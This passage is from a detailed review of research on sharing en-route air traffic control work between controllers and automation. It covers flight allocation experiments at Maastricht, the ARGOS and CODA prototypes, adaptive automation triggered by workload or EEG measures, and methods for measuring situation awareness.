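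The timing also started at different points. With visible traffic, it started when the controller made the keyboard entry, after studying the pair. With hidden traffic, it started before the controller had seen any aircraft, and the controller probably spent some of the first seconds untangling overlapping labels. Given that disadvantage, a gap of ten percentage points is surprisingly small.

Controllers who had not watched the traffic build up answered yes-or-no questions about it nearly as accurately, though about a second more slowly, and their workload was clearly lower. The evidence that their planning suffered is more convincing, but the display may have been partly responsible. When a controller solved a conflict by turning an aircraft off its route, the traffic disappeared from the display, and the controller had to switch it back on by hand to see when to turn the aircraft back.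 Some participants found this cumbersome, which may have pushed them towards cruder solutions such as a change of level.

The NASA team did not intend the hidden display as a real design, and they left out planning tools that would have helped controllers catch up. A controller with an ordinary conflict probe can still see the traffic, so the immediate loss should be smaller than in this study. Four days of simulation can't show whether controllers would gradually stop looking at the traffic after a year of reliable alerts.

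De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, cite the NASA work as showing that machine detection reduces awareness and leads to less optimised solutions. The evidence is better for the second claim than for the first. The group, from Delft University of Technology and the Maastricht centre, also has an objection that doesn't depend on the NASA results. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that dividing by function makes the controller and machine work in series. A controller who has to approve the machine's solution may need to repeat the whole analysis, which can take longer than solving the problem from scratch. And as the machine takes over more functions, the controller ends up supervising it, gets less practice and understands the traffic less well.

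They propose instead that the controller and the machine work in parallel on different aircraft. The controller would still practise every part of the job, but on fewer flights. The machine could begin with easy flights and receive harder ones as it improved, much as driverless taxis began in limited areas of a few cities. Some supervision would remain, because in the Delft concept the controller is responsible for every flight in the sector and can take back any that the machine is handling.

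### What makes a flight easy to hand over

To work out how handing over flights would change the job, the group drew flowcharts of how controllers find and solve conflicts. They relied on earlier research and on watching two controllers at Maastricht for two hours each, talking through decisions with them when the traffic allowed. According to the charts, a controller who is checking a pair of aircraft

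1. compares their levels, and drops the pair if they are at different levels and neither will cross the other's
2. compares their directions, and drops the pair if the tracks diverge
3. compares their speeds, which takes more effort, to judge whether they will reach the crossing point together
4. if still in doubt, selects both aircraft in a tool that calculates how close they will come.

When there is a conflict, the controller decides whether it needs action now. A distant conflict may disappear by itself, so waiting is often sensible, but busy controllers prefer to act at once so they can stop monitoring it. The controller then recalls a standard solution and works out a new one only if none fits.

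The charts help explain why a level overflight is so little trouble. The controller can rule out a conflict with most other traffic at the first step, whereas a climbing aircraft has to be checked against every flight whose level it will cross. Handing overflights to the machine saves little work, even though they are the obvious ones to hand over. In the 1990s, researchers proposed putting problem-free flights in a separate group, but the relief was limited because controllers already paid those flights little attention. To reduce the workload substantially, the machine also has to take flights that need clearances, and those are more likely to interfere with the controller's own flights.

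The flowcharts are a simplification. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) tried to measure the steps by showing controllers static traffic pictures, but this was difficult because experts skip steps and do several at once. A second experiment, in which controllers rated the complexity of single flights, was more useful for dividing up traffic. The controllers differed in their judgements but reliably identified the most and least complex flights. Complexity seemed to come mainly from a flight's possible interactions with others.

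### Sharing a sector with a machine

The group had already tried the idea with six working Maastricht controllers, four of whom were licensed for the simulated area. Each handled the same 95 minutes of traffic in two combined sectors over the Netherlands and part of Germany. There were 104 flights in all, with between 15 and 30 at any moment. A controller today would handle 20 to 25 in a sector of that size. As each flight arrived, the controller either took it or gave it to the machine, and could change the decision at any time. The display showed the controller's flights in green and the machine's in blue.

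The machine followed simple rules. It climbed its flights as early as possible, brought them down as late as possible, and kept them apart from each other by changing their levels. It couldn't turn an aircraft or send it direct to a later waypoint. The controller had to resolve any conflicts between the machine's flights and their own.

The display suggested whether the controller or the machine should take each flight, and each controller received suggestions based on a different scheme. Two schemes sorted flights by whether they had to change level by more than 2,000 feet, and two gave the machine one of the sectors. Of the other two, one suggested that the controller take every flight and the other that the machine do so. Most participants largely ignored the advice. Only one followed it closely, and three rejected dividing traffic by sector because they thought the choice should depend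 on the situation.

Overall, the machine had charge of flights for 77% of the flight time, yet the controllers issued 51% of the clearances. This was because controllers often took a flight briefly, gave it a clearance such as a shortcut, and then handed it to the machine. They also tended to hand a flight over once it had nearly reached its exit level and was clear of other traffic. They controlled 116 flights for a minute or less.

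The work was supposed to be divided by flight but ended up partly divided by function. Controllers issued every turn and shortcut because the machine could not, while the machine issued 70% of the level changes. Several controllers said they would have delegated more if the machine had been able to give shortcuts, so these proportions reflect the abilities of this particular machine as much as the idea of dividing work by flight.

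The experiment also does not show that sharing flights saves work. Controllers reported low workload, but it was not clearly related to the share of flights they delegated, and there was no run without the machine for comparison. The simulation was also unusually easy because all clearances went by data link, pilots obeyed instantly and there was no wind.

Controllers' trust in the machine was very low after ten minutes of training but had largely recovered by the end, mainly because they saw it perform well. Even so, only one of the six considered the arrangement teamwork. All of them wanted the machine to show where it would start and end each climb or descent. Several took flights back as a descent approached to rule out surprises, although they reported that the machine rarely surprised them.

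The most worrying result was that all six said they paid less attention to the blue flights, though they knew they were still responsible for them. Once, a green and a blue aircraft came into conflict at short range, and the controller learned of it from the short-term conflict alert. He said the blue one had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". One case in nine hours of simulated control is too few to estimate a rate, but it is the failure one would expect when a controller stops following half the traffic.

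### Who moves and who has to know

A conflict between an aircraft under the controller and one under the machine is called a mixed conflict. Suppose the controller is handling flight H and the machine is handling flight M, and both flights are cruising at level 360. Their paths cross in six minutes, when they will be less than 5 miles apart. M also has to descend to its exit level, and the machine plans to start that descent just before the crossing.

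If the controller sends H down to 350 to resolve the conflict, M will start descending as H passes and come down towards H's new level. The controller's solution works for the traffic on the display but doesn't account for the descent the machine is about to start. If the machine moves M to 350 instead, it can create a similar conflict, because the controller may be about to bring H down and may not have entered that plan anywhere. If both act, H and M can both end up at 350, in the same conflict 1,000 feet lower.

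| Solution | What the controller has to know | What data the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller sends H to 350 | When M will start down | H's new level, in time to delay M's descent |
| Machine sends M to 350 | That 350 is no longer free | Any plan to bring H down soon |
| Controller hands H to the machine | What else the machine may do with H | Any promise already made about H, such as an agreed exit level |

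A fixed rule about which side moves would prevent both from moving, but each side would still need information about the other's next step as well as the current positions. In the experiment, however, the machine showed only the clearances it had already issued.

In their task analysis, de Rooij and colleagues set out three possible rules for mixed conflicts, in which the controller has one aircraft and the machine has the other. First, the controller can solve every mixed conflict or hand over their aircraft so that the machine has both. Second, the machine can propose a solution, which in their view should need the controller's explicit consent if it involves moving the controller's flight. Third, the machine can steer its flights around the controller's, which saves the controller work but may be inefficient because only one of the two aircraft can move.

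The experiment used the first rule, on the assumption that the machine would have no information about the controller's plans. By 2024, de Rooij and colleagues had come to favour giving the machine authority to resolve mixed conflicts, because leaving them all to the controller forces the controller to keep watching the machine's flights. They acknowledge that the controller and the machine might then keep reacting to each other's moves. One remedy, borrowed from research on controllers who share airspace, is an algorithm that picks the aircraft whose route would change least and alerts the controller if the controller is responsible for it.

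Giving flights that are likely to interact to the same side, either the controller or the machine, would be better still, because it would leave few mixed conflicts. De Rooij tested this in a later, more realistic simulation, with a machine that could do more and communicated more. Controllers preferred the interaction-based scheme to a simpler one based on traffic flows, and it brought small gains in efficiency. The thesis also concludes that the machine should be able to issue the same instructions as a controller and should work to the same agreements with neighbouring sectors. The second requirement is difficult because some of those agreements are informal, as controllers at the AWARE trials pointed out.

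Sorting flights by interaction probably works best in light traffic, when it is least needed. If H interacts with M, and M with two other aircraft, all four belong in the same group, and in a crowded sector such groups may include most of the traffic. The machine must then be given either very little traffic or flights that are difficult to handle.

### ARGOS at Maastricht

ARGOS, the EUROCONTROL prototype that the British team called the nearest to operation, is the Maastricht centre's attempt to divide the work by flight. According to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), it grew from the idea of a system that could control traffic between one and three in the morning. The strategy rejects automating one function after another, on the grounds that this inevitably leads to a stage in which the software decides and people monitor it. Maastricht chose instead to aim for full automation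 in limited conditions and then widen them.

The plan sorts traffic into basic and complex. A basic flight, such as a high overflight, needs little attention. A complex one has to change level, perhaps several times, or may interact with several other flights. ARGOS would separate basic flights by itself and offer the controller solutions for complex ones. The strategy describes the controller as "barely in the loop" with basic traffic and unaware of some of the machine's decisions. It defends this by pointing out that controllers don't follow every aircraft all the time today, and asserts that ARGOS can bring them back in when necessary. The "sea of blue aircraft" is a small piece of evidence that bringing them back in will be difficult.

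ARGOS's usefulness will depend largely on how much traffic counts as basic. By 2019 the centre had a machine-learned model for sorting flights, but it still needed training and testing. EUROCONTROL's *Bridging Research and Operations* (2023) reports that 80% of Maastricht's flights climb or descend. In the Delft group's first experiment, 67 of the 104 flights left the simulated sectors at the same level they entered. The two figures may measure different things, since a flight can climb in one sector and cruise through the next, but the experiment may well have had a higher proportion of easy traffic than the centre usually sees.

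In the presentation *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, project manager Hendrickx says ARGOS must send flights direct to their exit point where it can, climb them early, bring them down late, and not keep changing its solutions. The separation it requires grows with the uncertainty of the prediction, from 5 miles now to 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The 2019 version required only 5.5 and 6.5 miles at those times. Under the newer rule, ARGOS would reject the 5-degree turn in the previous section's example because it left only 5.2 miles of separation nearly five minutes ahead.

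ARGOS would send clearances by data link. At present a pilot reads a spoken clearance back and the controller listens for mistakes. ARGOS would instead compare its clearance with data that the aircraft transmits. After clearing an aircraft to a new level, it would check the level that the crew have selected, and after clearing a new route, the path stored in the flight computer. This should catch a crew who accept one level and select another, but not a bad clearance that the crew carry out correctly.

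The 2019 strategy still listed legality, liability and certification as matters to assess. Contissa (2011) explained that liability in air traffic management had mainly rested with the people who do the controlling and navigating, and expected automation to disrupt this. For ARGOS, the centre had an analysis done with help from Deep Blue, an Italian consultancy that had earlier worked on the same question with the European University Institute. Hendrickx summarises the result as a shift in claims from individuals to organisations and producers, and from negligence to defectiveness. Courts would consider less often whether a controller had taken reasonable care, and more often whether the system was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

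That seems right for two basic flights that the machine brings together while the controller is properly busy elsewhere. The scheme fits mixed conflicts less well. A lawyer could call the system defective if the alert came late, or ask why the controller hadn't acted if it came in time. Controllers remain responsible for every flight even though the design encourages them to ignore most of them, so they have good reason to want liability settled before the system goes live. Hendrickx plans to use the existing certification process.

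Parts of what ARGOS needs are already in daily use. Maastricht has had an operational data link since 2001, and in 2022 it began exchanging data automatically with aircraft flight computers (CANSO, *EUROCONTROL MUAC and Indra launch the world's most advanced controller-pilot communication system*, 2022). Its controllers also get alerts for conflicts two and six minutes ahead and can test a heading or level before issuing it. Automatic handling of basic flights is still only planned. In May 2026 the centre was advertising for a contractor to program the ARGOS interface, with bids due on 22 June (EUROCONTROL, *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services*, 2026). As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that ARGOS is controlling live traffic. One slide in the 2019 strategy gives 12 December 2028 as the date for the new way of working.

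## Shifting work as the controller's load changes

A sector that takes all of a controller's attention at nine in the morning may be nearly empty by midnight, so designers can let the division of work change with the load. Researchers call this adaptive automation when the system makes the change and adaptable automation when the controller does. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, call a design hybrid if either side can make the change within set limits. The first Maastricht experiment on sharing flights was adaptable, because the controllers decided which flights to hand over and when to take them back.

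### The loop and its thresholds

An adaptive system runs a loop much like a thermostat's:

1. It measures the controller's load, or something that stands in for it.
2. It compares the measurement with a threshold.
3. If the load is too high, it moves a task to the machine.
4. It announces the change.
5. When the load has fallen, it hands the task back.

Moving the task changes the load the system measures, which can make the loop unstable. Suppose a load index runs from 0 to 100, the system takes one reading a minute, and the aid lowers the next reading by 10 points whenever it is on. With a single threshold of 70, the aid switches on at 70 or above and off below that. With two thresholds, it switches on at 70 but off only at 55 or below.

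| Minute | Load without the aid | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | Reads 66, stays off | Reads 66, stays off |
| 2 | 72 | Reads 72, switches on | Reads 72, switches on |
| 3 | 74 | Reads 64, switches off | Reads 64, stays on |
| 4 | 73 | Reads 73, switches on | Reads 63, stays on |
| 5 | 71 | Reads 61, switches off | Reads 61, stays on |
| 6 | 66 | Reads 66, stays off | Reads 56, stays on |
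| 7 | 62 | Reads 62, stays off | Reads 52, switches off |
| 8 | 60 | Reads 60, stays off | Reads 60, stays off |

With one threshold, the task switches between the controller and the system four times between minutes 2 and 5, although the traffic has hardly changed. The aid brings the load reading below 70, so the system hands the task back to the controller, and the load immediately rises again. With two thresholds, the task passes to the system once and returns to the controller once.

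The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the relief the aid gives. If the aid switched off at 62 instead of 55, a steady load of 71 would still make it switch every minute, because the reading would alternate between 71 and 61. The gap of 15 points covers the 10 points of relief and leaves 5 for random variation in the readings. Designers can also require a reading to stay past the threshold for some minimum time, so that a brief spike doesn't switch the aid. But a minimum time delays the help, and a wide gap keeps the aid on after the controller could manage without it, as in minute 6.

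### What the system can measure

Nobody can measure workload directly, so every system relies on a substitute.

| Trigger | When it responds | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a second task | After the controller has run out of spare attention | Counts attention that the aid itself takes up as extra load |
| Traffic or task forecast | Minutes ahead, if the forecast is good | Gives the same answer for a fresh controller and a tired one |
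| Brain or eye signals | Seconds to minutes after the change | Mistakes other influences, such as movement, for a change in load |
| Quality of the controller's decisions | After a mistake but before most of its consequences | Treats an unfinished plan as a mistake |
| The controller's request | When the controller notices and has time to ask | Comes late, or never, if the controller is very busy or drowsy |

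Only a forecast gives several minutes' notice. The other substitutes reflect the individual controller's experience more closely, but they may respond only after the controller is already in difficulty.

### Traffic and second-task triggers

Hilburn and colleagues (1997) tested the simplest trigger, the amount of traffic. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) reports that the participants were experienced controllers handling simulated arrivals. Their aid predicted trajectories, detected conflicts and advised on how to resolve them. It was always off, always on, or on only in heavy traffic. Mental workload increased least when the aid was on only in heavy traffic.

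The team also measured pupil diameter, which tends to grow with mental effort. In heavy traffic the controllers' pupils were about equally wide whether the aid was permanently on or permanently off. They may have reached their limit, but the result leaves some doubt about how much the aid helped when controllers most needed it. If the increase in workload was measured from light to heavy traffic, the adaptive scheme also had a built-in advantage over constant automation. Both gave the same help in heavy traffic, but the adaptive scheme gave none in light traffic, so its controllers started from a higher workload. That may be useful, since controllers need to stay involved in quiet periods, but it is a different benefit from reducing workload in heavy traffic.

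For their own experiment, Kaber and colleagues used 40 novices, all students with some experience of video games. Seven others had helped to set the test levels. Each participant had to clear aircraft flying towards the centre of a radar display before they reached it or collided. Most of the display was dark, so participants had to move a small window around to find the traffic. Clearing an aircraft took two mouse clicks and at least 30 seconds.

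At the same time, the student watched a gauge and pressed a key whenever its pointer drifted out of range. An experimenter used the student's performance on this second task to decide when to switch the aid on or off, without telling the student. The experimenter switched it on when the share of drifts the student caught fell one standard deviation below the student's average in training, and off when the share rose to one standard deviation above that average.

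There were five groups of eight. One group worked without any automation, and each of the others had help with one of the four stages in the model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens:

- acquiring information: the computer moved the window
- analysing information: a table listed each aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision
- deciding: a list put the aircraft in order of priority
- acting: the computer made the second click

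Automating the second click worked best, although its advantage while the automation was running was only marginally significant. In the second of two 20-minute trials, students who had this automation also did better during their manual periods than students who never had automation. The table of aircraft data worked worst. Students caught fewer gauge drifts with it than without it, probably because they spent time studying it.

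The loop therefore failed for this group. It depended on the aid freeing attention, but the table took attention away. Once the table was on, a student could get rid of it only by doing unusually well on the gauge, which the table made harder. The equivalent in the invented example would be an aid that raised the reading by 10 points instead of lowering it. Changing the thresholds can't fix that, so a designer has to check that an aid relieves its user before connecting it to a trigger.

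Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to automation that switches on and off when it handles perception or physical action than when it handles analysis or decisions. However, to make the groups' tasks about equally hard, the team showed five aircraft at a time to students with help in acquiring information or acting, and six to those with help in analysing or deciding. The score was the percentage of aircraft cleared, so the different numbers of aircraft could have affected the results. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. An aid that removes a chore is plausibly easier to adapt to than one that adds a table to read, but one game with eight students in each group is weak evidence for a general rule.

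### Stepping in after a bad decision

Controllers create some of their own workload. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, cite a study of operational short-term conflict alerts in which the controller's solution triggered further alerts half the time. The Delft team therefore tried to prevent this extra work by catching the decisions that create it.

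Their system counts the pairs of aircraft that will pass within 5 miles of each other in the next five minutes. It treats an instruction that increases this number as a bad decision. After one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the setting, it gives conflict-resolution advisories for 30 seconds. The participant has 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. If the participant does neither, the system carries it out, which is level 6 on the ten-step scale.

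Eighteen students and staff from the aerospace faculty took part. All had some experience with air traffic control from courses or earlier experiments, but none was a working controller. Each handled four 15-minute runs at twice normal speed, one at each setting and one without support. They could change only the aircraft's headings. The traffic had two crossing points, placed so that a careless solution at one would cause trouble at the other.

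Participants had fewer conflicts with the strictest setting, which stepped in after a single bad decision, than with the most lenient setting or no support. The median number of short-term conflict alerts was zero with the strictest setting and two under each of the other three conditions. Participants also gave fewer heading instructions, but they spent the time saved accepting and rejecting advisories, and their total number of actions did not fall.

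Workload ratings showed no significant improvement, and frustration contributed more to workload under the stricter settings. Participants complained that the advice interfered with their own plans. The system's solution was sometimes better, but often the participant was planning two or three instructions ahead and the system had no record of the plan. For example, a controller who turns one aircraft now, intending to turn another in a minute, can briefly create an apparent conflict. The trigger would count the first turn as a bad decision, and the system would offer a solution to a conflict the controller already planned to resolve.

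The strictest setting also switched the advisories on more often, so the experiment can't separate the value of helping after a bad decision from the value of helping more often. A run with the advisories on throughout, or on for the same total time at random moments, would have shown whether the trigger itself helped.

### Reading brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) can record brain activity continuously through electrodes on the scalp, without giving the controller another task. As mental effort increases, slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen, and alpha waves further back tend to weaken.

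Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested an EEG trigger on 12 students who were finishing their three-year controller training in Toulouse. A program learned each student's pattern from three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. It then calculated a workload score and averaged it over 30 seconds. When the score passed the student's personal threshold, the display changed in four ways:

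- it showed only critical alerts
- it highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio
- it made short-term conflict alerts more conspicuous
- it removed aircraft that had no relevance to the sector

The machine did not take over any control tasks, so this was the mildest form of adaptation. The changes switched on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic, as the designers intended. Students reacted faster with the adaptation available, and in hard traffic their EEG workload score was lower. They also rated their own workload lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

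These results are encouraging but easy to overinterpret. The EEG score both triggered the help and was used as evidence that it worked. A less cluttered display may also be easier to use at any workload, in which case the students could have had it throughout without wearing electrodes. The experiment compared the adaptive display only with one that never changed, not with one that was always simplified.

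On the calibration data, the program distinguished easy from hard traffic with 75% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Averaging over 30 seconds makes the score steadier but slower to respond. With the threshold about halfway between the easy and hard readings, the average would cross it roughly 15 seconds after a sudden jump in load.

Controllers can also have too little to do. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues built a system that returns work to controllers when their vigilance falls (*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, 2019). They tested it on 14 working Italian controllers, who supervised highly automated approach traffic modelled on Munich for 45 minutes at a time. In one run, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the system checked the controller's EEG every five minutes and lowered the automation if vigilance had been mostly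 low. The controller then had to accept aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand. The system also highlighted aircraft that the controller had not looked at and prompted the controller with questions about the traffic.

| Measure | Automation always high | Automation adapted to vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Time that the EEG program classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in vigilance score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |

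Eye tracking supported the EEG results, because controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner in the adaptive run. Questionnaires on workload and mind wandering showed no significant differences. The study did not measure how well the controllers performed, because they had almost nothing to do in the highly automated run.

The vigilance score may also have risen partly because the controllers were answering questions. Di Flumeri and colleagues calibrated the program on a quiet 15-minute run, labelling the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. They asked two questions about the traffic during those first five minutes, and controllers also had to answer questions at the lower level of automation. The team did not test switching at random times, but suggest it as a comparison for future work. They expect random switching to help less, though giving a bored controller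 something to do might help at almost any moment.

### CODA

The European CODA project, which ran from September 2023 to February 2026, tried to shift work before the controller's load rose. SESAR JU described an assistant that might raise the level of automation, switch on more tools or request that a sector be split. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, explains that for technical reasons the prototype only allocated flights between the controller and an AI assistant. The prototype forecast the traffic, the tasks this would create and the controller's resulting workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. On the lower automation setting, the controller had to approve each proposal. On the higher one, the system assigned selected flights itself, and the controller could take them back.

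Four controllers from the international federation of controllers' associations tried the prototype in Madrid in March 2025. They spoke to people playing the pilots, and the display marked the AI's flights with a yellow circle. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another, and peaked suddenly twice in the third. Bonelli reports fewer conflicts at peak traffic, better vigilance and situation awareness, and less stress and fatigue. Because only four controllers took part, these findings are useful mainly for improving the design.

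Mental workload did not change significantly. The team attributes this partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to the need to monitor the AI's flights. Practice should reduce the effort of learning, but controllers will still have to monitor those flights as long as they are responsible for them. The Maastricht controllers had avoided this burden by paying less attention to the machine's flights, but that is hardly a better solution.

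The forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. According to Bonelli, EEG reliably measured all four mental states as they occurred. CODA could therefore detect a controller's stress but was poor at predicting it, even though prediction was its main selling point.

### What controllers would let the assistant take

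Descriptions of CODA disagree about how much of the job it covers. Torsi and colleagues wrote of relieving the controller of maintaining separation, and the Madrid prototype gave whole flights to the AI. Veyrié and colleagues, who worked on the same project, exclude separation altogether. Their design has three modes:

- **Manual:** the assistant monitors and informs, and the controller assigns every task.
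- **Proactive-Light:** the assistant recommends taking a task and waits for approval.
- **Proactive-Strong:** the assistant starts to take a task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

The step from the light mode to the strong one is the step from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-step scale. To limit the harm that a missed notice can do, the assistant may take a task only if

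- the task doesn't create, change or replace a clearance related to separation or otherwise critical to safety
- it has no direct and immediate effect on separation
- its duration and consequences are limited
- the controller can see it, interrupt it and reverse it
- nothing in the traffic or in coordination with other sectors makes the handover ambiguous

Whether the assistant may help with an instruction depends on the instruction's purpose. The assistant may help with a speed change that smooths the traffic flow, but the controller handles one that keeps two aircraft apart. The controller also always handles conflict detection, conflict resolution, emergencies and any flight in a suspected conflict. Even a permitted task may be wrong to delegate at a particular moment, for instance when the controller is deliberately delaying an instruction to keep options open. The system has no data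 on that plan, so the controller has to be able to refuse the delegation.

These limits make the design much safer than one that takes over whole flights, but they reduce what it can achieve. Routine jobs such as changing a transponder code take little thought, so a controller who has to check the assistant's work may save no effort. Veyrié and colleagues present design requirements and do not claim that the design lowers workload.

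To choose a mode, the software rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), now and in the near future. It averages the present and future ratings for each, using weights set by the designer, and takes the highest of the three averages. With equal weights, medium traffic that will soon be high scores 2.5, and a relaxed controller does not lower that score. To prevent rapid switching between modes, the software uses separate thresholds and minimum times for moving up and down.

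The strong mode also requires a sufficiently confident estimate of the controller's mental state, but the written rule does not require that estimate to show any strain. Heavy traffic could therefore trigger the strong mode for a calm, capable controller as long as the sensors were working well. If an electrode came loose at the busiest moment, the system would return to the light mode and start requesting approval again. This is a cautious response to bad data, but it gives an overloaded controller more decisions to make.

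Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight expert controllers took part, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience. The firmest comments on timing came from the last workshop, which only two of the experts attended. They called a five-second veto "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before the assistant started it.

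Even 15 seconds may not be enough, since Chen and colleagues allowed nearly 18 seconds of radio time for a single turn. A controller who began speaking to a pilot just before the notice appeared could miss the whole window. This would happen fairly often, because the strong mode comes on when demand is high. If there is a reasonable delay before a task starts, letting the controller take it back until then is a better safeguard, because the controller does not have to read a notice immediately.

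The experts also wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan the traffic, and said that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". It is hard to give that much notice with a trigger based on brain signals, because an EEG score averaged over 30 seconds describes the recent past, and CODA's forecasts of mental state were only partly successful. Forecasts of traffic and tasks are much better suited to this. Brain signals might then confirm that the controller still needs a change the system has already announced.

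The controllers also wanted a plain warning of fatigue, with details available on request, instead of a continuous display of their mental state. They suggested alerting the supervisor if a controller was overloaded or tired. They recommended using the assistant in moderation so that controllers would keep their skills.

### Who should decide

The main argument for letting the system choose is that people ask for help too late. *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback* (Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons from research on airline crews. Company culture, rank or personality may make pilots reluctant to admit that they are overloaded. Busy pilots may also lack the attention to notice that a colleague is struggling.

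Their solution nevertheless leaves the pilots to decide whether to move a task. A display shows whether each of the two pilots has a low, medium or high workload, with a five-minute history, and alerts them when one is high and the other low. In a test with simplified cockpit tasks, crews with the display spent less time with an unbalanced workload and performed the tasks no worse. The experimenters set the workload themselves and showed those settings on the display, so the information was more reliable than any sensor's would be. The result applies most directly to an executive and a planner, who already take work from each other, and less directly to a controller and a machine.

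The main argument for letting the controller choose is that the system doesn't have the controller's plans, which is what frustrated the Delft participants. The controller also has to understand an unexpected change before working with it, which adds load at the worst time. But leaving every change to the controller adds work too, because the controller has to keep checking whether the current division of tasks still makes sense.

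Veyrié and colleagues want a hybrid, which looks right for a predictable peak in traffic. If the system proposes a change five minutes ahead, the controller has time to think and can take the plan for the traffic into account. Automatic switching is easier to defend for changes that do little harm if mistimed, such as highlighting the aircraft that is calling. Low vigilance is the hardest case to leave to the controller's own judgement, because a drowsy controller may be the last to notice it, but alerting the supervisor would at least involve someone more alert.

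None of the experiments settles whether the system or the controller should decide when the aid switches on and off. CODA had both an approval setting and an automatic one, but it tested only four controllers, too few to show which is better. A more informative experiment would give working controllers the same aid for the same total time, switched by the system in some runs, by the controller in others, and at random in the rest. If random switching worked as well as switching based on the electrode readings, the electrodes would be unnecessary.

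## Keeping a shared picture of the traffic

A controller who takes a flight back from an aid has to know where the flight is, what the aid has told the crew and what other traffic lies ahead. The aid needs matching data when it takes a flight from the controller. Researchers call a person's grasp of these things situation awareness. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, found no agreed definition of the term, but noted that many researchers cite the one by Endsley. It has three levels, which Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness*, illustrate with a pair of aircraft:

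1. Perception: the controller notices that both are at the same level.
2. Comprehension: the controller realises that their routes cross.
3. Projection: the controller works out when and where they will lose separation.

Each level depends on the one before it but doesn't follow automatically. A controller may read flight level 360 on both labels and still miss that the aircraft's paths will cross, because one aircraft usually turns off before that point and the controller expects it to do so again.

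### What the two sides have to share

Samardžić and colleagues describe team awareness as the overlap between what the individual members are aware of. For a controller and an aid, the overlap has to cover:

- the traffic, including each aircraft's position, route and cleared level
- intent, meaning what each side plans to do next and with which aircraft
- who has which task or flight
- the limits of each side, such as agreements with neighbouring sectors that the software doesn't include, or a controller who is too busy to answer

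Designers most easily overlook a partner's limits. Svensson, whose 2020 work Samardžić and colleagues draw on, calls knowledge of these limits "boundary awareness". Torsi and colleagues point out that learned models are vulnerable in situations unlike their training data. A controller therefore needs to know, for example, that a model trained on ordinary days may predict badly when storms have closed half the sector.

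Much of the other information doesn't need to be shared between the controller and the aid. With 20 aircraft in the sector, an aid checks 190 pairs, and the controller doesn't need the results for pairs with plenty of room between them. When a pilot asks for a lower level, the aid needs the level but not the pilot's reason for wanting it.

### Measuring awareness

The simplest way to measure controllers' awareness is to ask them how aware they felt, but people can't rate their grasp of something they missed. Researchers therefore also test controllers' memory, time their answers to questions or track their eyes.

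The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests memory. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks questions about the traffic at each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The score is the share of correct answers. Relying on memory is a weakness, because controllers have little need to memorise what a display shows them all the time. Willems and Truitt cite research in which controllers could not recall the exact altitudes of two aircraft but knew which was higher. Those controllers would score badly on a question about exact altitudes even though their picture of the traffic was usable.

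SAGAT can also give too much weight to aircraft that don't matter at that moment. Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, mention two earlier air traffic experiments in which SAGAT detected little or no difference between conditions. In their version, they showed participants the positions of the three most relevant aircraft, such as those in conflict, and asked only about these three.

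The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures a controller's awareness while the traffic keeps running and the display stays on. The experimenter rings the controller's landline, as a neighbouring sector would, and asks something like which of two flights is higher. The time the controller takes to pick up indicates workload. The time taken to answer the question indicates awareness, because a controller who has to search the display answers more slowly than one who already knows where to look. But the calls add work, and a question may draw attention to an aircraft the controller had neglected. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) use such questions to keep people engaged while supervising automated control.

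Eye tracking records continuously without interrupting anyone, but a controller can look at a label without taking it in. Looking longer doesn't mean understanding more, either. Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) found in *Deliverable 5.2* that controllers with good awareness fixed their gaze less on particular aircraft or conflicts and were better at filtering out non-critical information.

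Each method misses something different, so it makes sense to use several. EATMP's *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems* (2003), a European report on controllers and automation, reviewed nine existing measures and proposed two new ones, one using live questions and the other a questionnaire.

### How the aid gets the controller's decisions

Radar gives an aid the position of every aircraft, but it shows a turn only after the aircraft has started turning, and it never shows the reason. To predict the traffic correctly, the aid also needs the clearances that controllers give pilots.

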